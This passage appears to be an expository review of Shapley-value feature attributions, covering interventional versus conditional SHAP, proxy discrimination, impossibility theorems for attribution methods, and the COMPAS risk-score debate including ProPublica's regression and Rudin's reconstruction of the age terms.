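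*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers the extreme case, in which two yes-or-no features are always equal and the model returns the first. When both are 1, each gets a conditional value of ¼, so the unused feature gets as much credit as the used one. Janzing and colleagues attribute this to confusing a person's features with the values entered into the computer. A person's race and arrest record may be connected, but within the computer only the entry for the record affects the output. To measure an entry's effect, they recommend the interventional calculation, which changes that entry without adjusting the others to match.

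Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that SHAP should be defined with the interventional expectations, and that researchers improving estimates of the conditional ones were making SHAP worse.

Conditional values can also make the opposite mistake. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) considers the model $f=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, where the features have a correlation of $\rho$, and derives the conditional value

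$$\phi_1=x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(x_1+x_1^2-x_2-x_2^2-1\bigr)+\frac{x_1x_2}{2}$$

With $\rho=0.8$, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, this is exactly zero, although the model uses $x_1$ twice. The paper prefers value functions that remove the middle term. $x_1$ would then get 2, its own contribution plus half of the interaction.

A zero therefore means little until we know which $v$ produced it, as *Null importance* (2026) argues. In the court example, race does not improve the prediction once every other feature is known. But its Shapley value averages its contribution over all subsets of the other features, including those without priors, where race does help.

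### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who use a model to learn about the world may not mind if an explanation credits a feature the model leaves out. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between versions of Shapley values should depend on the application, and they test this with linear models.

In one study, researchers used data on 25,535 people from an American health survey to build a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They then included body mass index, which the model did not use, among the features to explain. Interventional Shapley values gave it zero credit. Conditional Shapley values gave it some credit because it is correlated with the model's inputs, and the credit for the other features fell. The conditional explanation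 therefore depended on which unused features the researchers included.

Chen and colleagues give a smaller example, explaining the output of $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ when every feature equals 1 and has an average of 0. If the features are independent, both versions give 1, 2 and 3. If the last two have a correlation of $\rho$, their conditional values are $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$. As the correlation approaches 1, these two values both approach 2.5, though the model's weights have not changed.

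As their example of being true to the model, the researchers used records from the lending site LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one after another, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

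This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value (its weight times its distance from the average) is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets the feature to its average. The test therefore measured the same quantity as the interventional values. It does confirm that conditional values can lead applicants to try to change features that the model ignores, but it doesn't show that the advice would work in practice, where an applicant who takes a better-paid job may also reduce her time in her current job.

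Chen and colleagues made the case for being true to the data with an example from genetics. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, at every position in the list. The lasso could drop one of the 40, but conditional values still gave that gene credit because it was correlated with a gene the lasso kept.

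A biologist looking for genes to test would want that list, but it is a worse guide to what the lasso computes. The biologist could do without conditional values. Chen and colleagues did about as well with interventional values after switching to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

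### Impossible people

Interventional values can include the model's outputs for impossible inputs. The court example avoids this problem because black defendants with few priors and white defendants with many really exist. But a lender's model might take in income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. If the software keeps an applicant's income and debt but draws the ratio from someone else, the three numbers contradict each other. No such case appeared in the training data, so the model's output could be almost anything, but it still goes into the average.

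*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested interventional and conditional Shapley values on synthetic data. Each case had 20 features, which normally took nearly the same value. In 1% of cases, the first five features took the opposite value, and the researchers trained a model that identified these outliers with perfect accuracy. They counted an explanation as correct if the first five features got the five largest Shapley values. Interventional values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The interventional calculation mixed features from different cases, which created new outliers, so it compared the original outliers with artificial ones.

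The result is strong evidence against using interventional values to learn why a case is unusual. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because Frye and colleagues checked the explanations against how they had generated the data, not against the model's calculation. A model might detect every outlier while relying mainly on a few of the features.

*RelShap* (2026) tries to avoid impossible inputs when one feature determines another. In its example, $x_1$ is a whole number from 1 to 8 and $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, rounded up. If $x_1$ is known to be 5, the method sets $x_2$ to 3. If only $x_2$ is known to be 3, $x_1$ could be 5 or 6. A one-way version of the method still draws $x_1$ from its whole range, while a two-way version draws only 5 or 6. Even the one-way version breaks the dummy axiom, under which a feature the model doesn't use gets no credit. If a model read only $x_2$, $x_1$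 would still get credit because it determines $x_2$.

Users may not notice the problem. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several versions of Shapley values. The one they rated clearest draws each missing feature separately, so it produces even more impossible combinations than the usual interventional version.

### When a zero hides a proxy

A company that wanted to discriminate by race could delete race from its model and use postcodes instead. The interventional values for race would then correctly be zero, and the company could show them to a regulator.

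Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but its conditional values resembled those of the original.

The trick is easy to write down. If the other features together determine sex, $x_1=\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n)$, then one can substitute that expression wherever the model uses sex:

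$$\tilde f(x_2,\dots,x_n)=f\bigl(\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n),x_2,\dots,x_n\bigr)$$

The new formula does not contain sex but gives the same output for every real person. Frye and colleagues conclude that the two models have the same gender bias and that interventional values hide it. The zero still correctly indicates that the model does not read sex. It would mislead only someone who took it to mean that men and women with otherwise similar prospects fare equally.

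Conditional values have a matching weakness, which Frye and colleagues regard as a strength. They are the same for any two models that agree on all real cases, because they are computed only from the models' outputs on those cases. So they cannot show which of the two models a company is using. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a related result about decision rules. Wherever background knowledge supplies a proxy for a protected attribute, one can construct two equivalent decision processes, one of which counts as biased. Which one the company runs may matter a great deal in some legal settings.

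Even when the correlation is imperfect, credit for race does not prove that a model uses it. Suppose the court's model used race and ignored priors. For the black defendant with many priors, the conditional values would be 0.375 for race and 0.125 for priors. Both factors get credit in this model and in the original. An auditor could determine whether the model uses race by changing the entry for race and running the model again.

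A conditional value of zero doesn't show that a model is fair, either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives an example in which $x_1$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected feature is its square (1 or 4), and the model's output depends only on $x_1$. The protected feature's interventional value is zero because the model doesn't use it. Its conditional value is also zero because $x_1$ averages 0 in each group, so knowing the group doesn't change the expected output.

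But the groups are treated differently if a bank uses the output to make decisions. Suppose the output is $x_1$ and the bank lends to people who score above 1.5. Half of the group with a protected value of 4 would get loans, and nobody in the other group would. Conditional values for the bank's yes-or-no decision would reflect this difference, but those for the score do not.

### A flaw in the whole approach?

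Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. Interventional values depend on how a model behaves on inputs it was never trained for. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but show no bias on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses. For these models, the explanation is wrong even about what the model reads.

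Conditional values avoid those inputs but require an estimate of how the features are related, for each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features. They also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose the court's town is so segregated that everyone north of the river is black and everyone south of it is white, and the analyst adds "side of the river" to the list. For the black defendant with many priors, the conditional values become

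$$\phi_{\text{priors}}=\tfrac13(0.6)+\tfrac23(0.4)\approx 0.467\qquad \phi_{\text{race}}=\phi_{\text{river}}=\tfrac13(0.2)\approx 0.067$$

The credit for race has fallen by a third, from 0.1 to 0.067, while race and its duplicate together get 0.133. The model has not changed and reads neither column. Two auditors could reach different figures for the influence of race because one had included an extra column.

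Kumar and colleagues also object to properties of Shapley values that have nothing to do with correlation. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. With two features valued at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the smaller value would double the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one would raise it by only 1%. In another example, a person's score is $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0. Someone with $x=1$ scores 2, so $x$ gets an attribution of +2, and that person might try to raise $x$ further. But the score is already at its maximum, so raising $x$ would lower it.

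They conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general way to measure feature importance. Chen and colleagues reply that each version makes sense in its proper context, and their argument is stronger on the choice between versions. The interventional side of the catch-22 is also less bad, because an extra column that the model doesn't read cannot change interventional values. The two auditors would therefore agree if they used those values. The examples of multiplication and the curved score are harder to answer, because they apply to both versions. They show that people cannot safely use the attributions as advice, though not that the attributions are false.

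Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional values by default for tabular data, but they also recommend discussing conditional values when the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. They want researchers to state which value function they used, since "the Shapley value" of a feature depends on that choice. This is sensible advice for a paper, and a defendant who receives only a list of numbers would need the same information and probably someone to explain it.

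### Looking for proxies directly

Conditional values can reveal a proxy, which is the best argument for them, but an auditor who knows each defendant's race can compare the model's outputs instead. The model outputs 1 for 60% of black defendants and 20% of white ones. The conditional value of 0.1 for race is half the difference between the black defendants' 60% and the overall 40%, so it contains less information than the two rates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to find proxies, such as analysing correlations.

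*FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for finding unfairness in neural networks, shows why it is worth comparing a feature's importance with the model's predictions for different groups. In a network trained on census data, race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates. The paper suggests that race affected the predictions through proxies. The ratio is consistent with this, but it cannot identify the proxies or show whether using them was justified.

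Comparing rates can miss unequal treatment too. Ferrara describes a model that adds two features, where one group tends to gain on the first and lose on the second, and the other group does the reverse. The groups' total scores have the same distribution, so their rates match. Ferrara proposes training a second model, an "inspector", to predict people's group from the Shapley values of the other features. If it does better than chance, the explanations differ between the groups. In the court example, an inspector given only the interventional values for priors could predict race correctly for 70% of defendants, even though race itself gets a value of zero.

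When Ferrara compared the two versions of Shapley values on census data, the inspector's score for telling two racial groups apart was 0.736438 with interventional values and 0.736439 with conditional ones, where 0.5 is chance. The near tie is unsurprising because both the model and the inspector were linear. Each version mixes the same inputs in different proportions, and a linear inspector can largely undo the mixing. The choice might matter more for more complicated models.

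An auditor can also test the inputs without explaining the model. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a single criterion for deciding whether a feature, such as a ZIP code, surname or occupation, is closely enough related to a protected group to count as a proxy. If a company finds a proxy, removing it may make the model less accurate, but keeping it may bring trouble with regulators. Checking features one at a time may not be enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a combination of features can reveal a protected attribute, as browsing history can reveal gender.

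## What mathematics proves about the limits of attributions

A higher income would raise the refused applicant's score, as her SHAP value of +5 for income might suggest, but her −6 for years in her job does not mean that staying longer would lower it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) proves that using the sign of an attribution to infer how changing a feature would affect the score can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers attribution methods that have the sum property and are linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP are two such methods.

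### Attributions as tests

Suppose someone has the attribution but not the model, and wants to know whether the model's output rises with a feature near a given input or stays flat. A test is any rule that turns the attribution into one of these two answers, such as "answer 'rises' if the attribution is above 0.5". The rule may involve tossing a coin.

Sensitivity is how often the test gives "rises" when the output does rise, and specificity is how often it gives "flat" when the output is flat. Bilodeau and colleagues use the worst case for both, which is the lowest rate for any model that fits the description. Somebody who ignored the attribution and answered "rises" at random 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Answering "rises" more often would increase one rate and reduce the other by the same amount, so the two always add up to 1. The theorem is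 that no test that uses only the attribution can beat this:

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

The argument assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the case doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere, which is easily true of neural networks. It also assumes that the baseline includes some inputs from outside the neighbourhood in question.

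### A one-feature example

Take a model with one feature $z$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and explain its output at $z=0.1$. With only one feature, the sum property leaves a method no choice. The attribution has to be the output at 0.1 minus the average output. Here are five possible models:

| Output from −0.1 to 0.3 | Output elsewhere | Average output | Attribution at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
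| $z-0.1$ (rises) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (flat) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $z-0.1$ (rises) | −1.25 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 (flat) | −1.25 | −1 | 1 |
| $0.1-z$ (falls) | −1.25 | −1 | 1 |

All five models output 0 at 0.1. The interval from −0.1 to 0.3 holds a fifth of the inputs, and every model averages zero there, so an output of −1.25 for the other four fifths brings the overall average to −1. The first model rises at 0.1 but its feature gets no credit, while the fourth is flat and its feature gets full credit. (Steep ramps could replace the jumps, so that a neural network could compute the functions. The constants would change slightly.)

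The same trick works for any attribution. If a model has the shape $g$ on a neighbourhood that contains a share $p$ of the inputs, and $g$ averages $m$ there, the attribution will equal $a$ if the output everywhere else is

$$c=\frac{g(x)-a-pm}{1-p}$$

To prove the theorem, let $h(a)$ be the probability that a test outputs "rises" when the attribution is $a$. Some rising model has the attribution $a$, so the sensitivity is at most $h(a)$. Some flat model also has this attribution, so the specificity is at most $1-h(a)$. Their sum is therefore at most 1.

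With several features, we can build a model by adding together a separate function of each. Linearity lets us analyze these functions separately, and SHAP and integrated gradients give each feature its own function's value minus that function's average. The one-feature construction therefore works for every feature. If the features are also independent, conditional and interventional Shapley values are equal, so conditional values fail on these models too.

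The gradient, which lacks the sum property, is 1 for the first model and 0 for the fourth. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed at questions where SHAP and integrated gradients fail. The sum property causes this failure because it makes the attribution depend on the model's outputs for inputs far from the case, although the property is usually considered an advantage.

A closer baseline can help, but the analyst has to know which question she is asking before she chooses it. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to baseline cases near the one being explained and still satisfies all of Shapley's axioms. This method can show that an output is lower than those of all its neighbours, even when it is above the overall average. But if the baseline were spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.3, the rising and flat models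 would both get an attribution of 0 at 0.1, because the rising model's higher outputs on one side would cancel its lower ones on the other. A baseline spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 would give them different attributions, 0.1 and 0.

### How often attributions mislead

The five models are contrived, but ordinary models can behave the same way. In Kumar and colleagues' example of a curved score, a feature had a positive attribution even though raising the feature would have lowered the score.

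Such errors can be common even for a simple model. Suppose the model squares its only feature, $z$. If $z$ is again spread evenly between −1 and 1, $z^2$ averages ⅓, so the attribution of $z$ is negative when $z$ is between −0.58 and 0.58 and positive otherwise. But as $z$ increases, $z^2$ falls until $z$ reaches 0 and then rises. The sign of the attribution therefore gives the wrong direction for half of all inputs.

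Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained neural networks. They tested whether attributions could help with recourse, where a person wants to know which change would improve the output, and with finding spurious features, which a model uses but shouldn't. Gradients and LIME did better than SHAP and integrated gradients in some tests, but all the methods failed in others. The theorem alone doesn't rule out attributions that almost always work, so the experiments add evidence of failures in trained models. They also show that dropping the sum property doesn't always solve the problem.

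Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no single attribution method can meet two reasonable demands for every model. The first is that an attribution should point towards a change that would help the person concerned. The second is that a tiny difference between two people should not produce a large difference in their attributions.

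To see why with a single feature, suppose a model approves people whose value is at most −1 or at least 1, and anyone can change their value by up to 1. A person at −0.1 can only succeed by lowering their value, so they need a negative attribution, while a person at 0.1 needs a positive one because they can only succeed by raising it. If attributions change smoothly between these two people, somebody in between must get zero, even though a change would have helped them too. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing a method to return several attributions for one case, so that the person in the middle could see both routes.

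### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated November 2026, consider a much weaker requirement. They ask whether an explanation can give its reader any information about the model's outputs for other cases.

Their definition starts from a class $\mathcal F$ of functions, which contains every model that the reader's background knowledge allows. When the reader learns the output for a case $x_0$, she can discard the functions that give a different output there. Those that remain form $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. When she receives the explanation, she can also discard any function that would have had a different one, which leaves $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample $S$ of cases,

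$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

In words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation excludes at least one combination of outputs that was possible before. This differs from faithfulness, because an "explanation" that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful but excludes nothing.

If the refused applicant knows that the lender's formula is linear, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. It gives her the weights, which are 0.5, −1 and 2. Since her score is 31, she can work out that the constant is 20 and then compute anyone's score.

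Now suppose she knows only that the formula is within 0.01 points of a linear one. The lender might have added $0.01\sin(1000\times\text{income})$, which changes scores by at most 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 10, so the gradient for income could be anything from −9.5 to 10.5. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are completely uninformative for such "noisy linear" functions. Given any finite list of other applicants, one can draw a circle around this applicant small enough to exclude them all, give the function the reported gradient inside the circle, and leave its outputs for the others unchanged.

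Limiting how steep the function can be is not enough, because the slope could still change immediately beyond the applicant's income. The curvature, or how fast the slope changes, must also be limited. Suppose the applicant knew that the slope for income could change by at most 0.05 for each extra thousand dollars. Starting from 0.5, the slope could not reach zero before her income had risen by ten thousand dollars, and her score would rise by at least 2.5 points over that range. She needs nine points, so this wouldn't get her the loan, but she could rely on the conclusion.

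SHAP values draw on more of the model than a gradient does, but they depend only on the average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant being explained. If features are continuous, a random list of other applicants will almost certainly include nobody with exactly her income, debt or time in the job. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore give everyone on the list any outputs at all without changing her SHAP values. A tree with at most three levels of questions has at most eight different outputs, and fitting some of the applicants restricts the outputs it can give the rest, so SHAP is informative about such a tree.

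The result holds even for additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. SHAP should do best with these, because it recovers each function's contribution exactly. But the applicant would learn only how much an income of 60 thousand contributed relative to the average. If the function can be a tree of any depth, an income of 61 thousand might contribute a very different amount.

Jessica Hullman's blog post about a 2023 talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper, describes an attempt to extend SHAP beyond additive models with n-Shapley values, which include interactions among up to $n$ features. These values recover a model faithfully if $n$ is at least the size of the model's largest interaction. With 20 features, an explanation with all the pairs would have 210 terms, and one with every possible interaction would have more than a million. Hullman concludes that the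 guarantees hold in simple settings, where people hardly need explanations.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals and for anchors. An anchor is a rule such as "income below 70 and debt above 20". It is reported with its precision, the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same output as the person. The table lists their main results.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
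|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with limited slopes | a function with limited slopes and curvature |
| SHAP (interventional) | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
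| Nearest counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

If a rule has a precision of 100%, the reader knows the model's output for everyone who satisfies it, but at 95%, the other 5% of cases could include everyone on a finite list.

The nearest counterfactual is informative for a similar reason, since everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as she did. The nearest change that would get her the loan is about $860 more income, $1,710 less debt and 3.4 more years in the job, a distance of 3.9 in the units of the loan formula. Paying off $9,000 of debt would also get her the loan, but it is a larger change in those units. She could infer that the lender would refuse anyone less than 3.9 units from her. In practice, counterfactual software uses search methods that are not guaranteed to find the nearest change.

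### Averages over many explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that when a single explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. For anchors, the proof assumes that the rules do not overlap. This result seems to cast doubt on the common scientific practice of averaging a feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases and dropping the feature if the average is small.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, find that the usual way of using these values to discard features is unsafe but can be repaired. They constructed a model with two features and data that all lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, although the model's output there clearly depends on that feature. Interventional SHAP also uses the model's outputs for inputs off the ring, and they chose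 those outputs to make the first feature's SHAP values zero on the ring.

Their repair is to shuffle each column of the data table separately, then compute and average the SHAP values on the shuffled rows. They prove that a feature's SHAP values are zero for every combination the shuffling could produce if and only if the model's output never depends on the feature for those combinations. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the average absolute value is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

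$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon$$

where the average is over shuffled data. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, even if its results are far from the true Shapley values.

This guarantee can be very loose. A function that always returns 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is useful only when $d^2\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. With 20 features, the average SHAP value would have to be below 0.000625. The shuffled data also include combinations of features that no real person could have, so $g$ could do well on average and still be wrong for many real people.

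The KernelSHAP guarantee uses a finite sample, but it does not contradict the result about many explanations, because its bound includes an extra term for the gap between KernelSHAP's results on the sample and the values they approach as the sample grows. That gap depends on the model and is usually small, but someone who knew nothing about the model could not be sure of this from the sample.

### Worst cases and background knowledge

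Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if the model is already simple. If true, this would support Rudin's preference for interpretable models without relying on her claim that explanations must be wrong. Their theorems prove something weaker. A decision tree with 50 levels can have more than a quadrillion leaves, too many for anyone to read, yet its depth is limited and SHAP is informative about it. Every model that fits in a computer has some limit, so the important question is whether the reader knows of one.

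Informativeness is also a weak requirement. An explanation meets it by ruling out even one combination of outputs on some samples, and the definition gives no way to find out which combination is ruled out. Günther and colleagues accept this and describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

The negative results are also strict because they concern only what a reader can conclude with certainty. If a model could be any continuous function, knowing its outputs for a thousand applicants would not determine its output for the next one. People still learn from examples because they assume that similar cases usually get similar outputs. An engineer who assumes the same about a gradient may be right most of the time, and Günther and colleagues agree that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs. A rejected applicant who wants to challenge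 a decision is in a weaker position because she cannot check whether the assumption holds for this model. The lender could help by telling her how quickly the model's scores can change as its inputs change.

Both theorems apply even when the lender is honest and the calculation is correct. The applicant can have exact SHAP values and understand how SHAP works, and may still be unable to answer her question from them. But the two papers support different conclusions. Günther and colleagues show that a reader needs background knowledge, which is true of almost any inference from limited evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a reader can be unable to answer a question about the model from SHAP or integrated gradients, even when a few well-chosen queries to the model would settle it.

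### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the one-feature example, an analyst could compare the outputs at 0.1 and 0.2, which differ by 0.1 in the rising models and are equal in the flat ones. A loan officer could rerun the model with the refused applicant's debt lowered by a thousand dollars at a time and would see the decision change at the ninth step. LIME and KernelSHAP also query the model many times, but they reduce the results to one number per feature, which may measure something other than what the user wants to know.

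Random queries can work when the question involves many features. If a model behaves differently in a share $q$ of the neighbourhood, the chance that $n$ random queries all miss the difference is $(1-q)^n$. For a difference that affects 5% of the neighbourhood, 90 queries reduce this chance to about 1%, however many features there are.

Queries also have a worst case, since no finite number of them can rule out a very narrow spike in the model's output. Background knowledge again helps. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit and the analyst varies a single feature, querying at intervals of $s$, every output in between is within $Ls/2$ of the output at the nearest queried point.

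*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) applies direct querying to recourse. A feature is responsive if a person could change the model's decision by changing that feature alone. The researchers trained a boosted decision tree model, which gave 23,459 people an unfavourable prediction. For each feature that one of these people could act on, they sampled the values the person could reach and ran the model on them. They then checked whether the features that SHAP and LIME highlighted were responsive. The highlighted feature was responsive in 10.7% of explanations in one situation they examined and 20.6% in another. They conclude that people cannot reliably get a better decision by following these standard explanations.

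Responsiveness describes only the model, so a query that raises the applicant's income alone will give the wrong forecast if she has to change jobs to earn more. A person who doesn't know what might be wrong with a model may also not know what to ask. An attribution can suggest a possible problem, which a query can then check. The lender can run these queries at any time, but the applicant usually cannot run the model.

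## Does the COMPAS risk score use race?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that courts, jails and parole boards across the United States have used. Northpointe, also known as Equivant, owns the formula and keeps it secret. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items on a defendant's record and on matters such as work, education and drug use, but none is about race.

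Whether COMPAS uses race therefore depends on whether other items act as proxies for it. One item, for example, is about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays above the minimum wage.

Outside researchers cannot run the COMPAS software and have only the scores of real people and part of the information used to compute them. They therefore cannot test whether the score uses race by changing one answer and running the software again. They also cannot use LIME or KernelSHAP, which require running the model on altered inputs.

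### ProPublica's regression

The dispute began in 2016, when the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published the article *Machine Bias*. It reported that, after controlling for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher risk score for any new crime and 77% more likely to get a higher risk score for violent crime.

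ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 pretrial cases. They added criminal records by matching names and dates of birth. When they checked 400 cases at random, 3.75% had errors.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted anything from 5 up, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a higher score. It then fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to 6,172 defendants:

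$$\Pr(\text{higher general score})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=-1.526+0.477\,\text{black}+0.269\,\text{priors}+\dots$$

The dots stand for sex, three age groups, other racial categories, the seriousness of the charge and any new offence within two years. This regression is a surrogate for COMPAS.

The 45% figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and commits no new one. Under the formula, he has a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and a 25.9% chance if he is black, which is 45% higher. For the violence score, the chances are 9.6% and 17.0%, which gives the 77% figure. If the same man had ten priors, his chance of a higher general score would be 76% if white and 84% if black, which is only 10% higher. The headline figures therefore don't apply to defendants in general. Still, the race coefficient for the general score is nearly seven times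 its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

The meaning of the race coefficient is less clear. In the same regressions, women are 19% more likely than comparable men to get a higher general score but only about half as likely to get a higher violence score. Northpointe's published equation for the violence score includes neither sex nor race. If the equation lists the right inputs, the coefficient for sex must reflect inputs that ProPublica did not have, and the coefficient for race could too.

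ProPublica's other 45% figure is an error rate. Among people with no new offence within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white ones had received a medium or high score. These error rates matter a great deal to the people COMPAS wrongly labels, but they cannot show which inputs the formula uses. Rudin and two co-authors later found in the same data that a model that uses only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by this measure.

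### A different test of bias

Northpointe rejected ProPublica's claims of racial bias, using its own definition of fairness. The criminal-justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also criticized ProPublica's analysis in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), but stressed that they were not endorsing COMPAS.

They wanted to know whether a given score means the same thing for black and white defendants. Using ProPublica's data on 5,278 people, they found similar rates of rearrest in each category:

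| COMPAS category | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They also compared pairs of defendants, one with a new arrest and one without. The one with the new arrest had the higher score 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% among black defendants. Adding race to a person's score, age and sex did not significantly improve their prediction of rearrest.

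This is good evidence that COMPAS predicts about equally well for both groups, but it comes from what happened after defendants were scored, so it doesn't show whether race went into the score. A formula that openly added points for race could pass the same test. If black and white defendants with the same record were rearrested at different rates, such a formula might even pass more easily than one that ignored race.

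Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica examined people awaiting trial, whereas Northpointe had developed the recidivism scores for people on probation or parole. That difference may affect how accurate the scores are, but Broward County did use them for pretrial defendants. Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. When they counted only high scores as predictions of crime, the false-positive rates fell from 42% to 14% for black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to nearly three.

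They also found it odd that ProPublica had used later offending to predict an earlier score. A later arrest cannot affect a score that already exists, but it may still be useful as a control because it can carry information about questionnaire answers that ProPublica lacked. They thought black defendants' higher average scores simply reflected their higher rate of rearrest. ProPublica had controlled for later offending, but a yes-or-no record of two years is a rough measure of risk. A real difference in risk could remain after this control and appear as a coefficient for race.

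### The lower edge of the scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula itself. They started from the equation for the violence score in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. In symbols, it is

$$\text{score}=-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,V+w_4\,E+w_5\,N$$

where $V$, $E$ and $N$ are subscales for history of violence, work and education, and history of noncompliance. Each subscale combines several questionnaire items. The guide does not give the weights or explain how the items combine. The result is a raw score, which Northpointe converts to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores in the local population.

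Only the two age terms can lower the raw score, and the researchers used this fact to isolate them. Every other term either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. When the other terms add nothing, the score depends only on age, so the lowest score at each age shows what the age terms contribute.

At a given age, the lowest COMPAS raw scores belong to people whose first arrest is the current one and who have the lowest possible value on every subscale. The researchers assumed that their data contained at least one such person at most ages, that the formula adds up separate terms, and that only age can contribute a negative amount. Under these assumptions, the lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age should trace the age part of the formula. If Northpointe's equation were exact, this edge would be a straight line.

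It was not. The edge falls steeply among young defendants and flattens among older ones. Rudin and colleagues removed a handful of people who lay well below it, probably because of wrong ages, and fitted a bent line to the rest. For the general score, they used 100 people and got

$$f(\text{age})=\begin{cases}-0.056\,\text{age}-0.181 & \text{up to } 33.27\\ -0.033\,\text{age}-0.961 & \text{from } 33.27 \text{ to } 49.82\\ -0.021\,\text{age}-1.534 & \text{above } 49.82\end{cases}$$

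The line for the violence score, fitted to 92 people, bends more sharply. It falls by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22, by 0.070 a year from then until 48, and by 0.026 a year after that.

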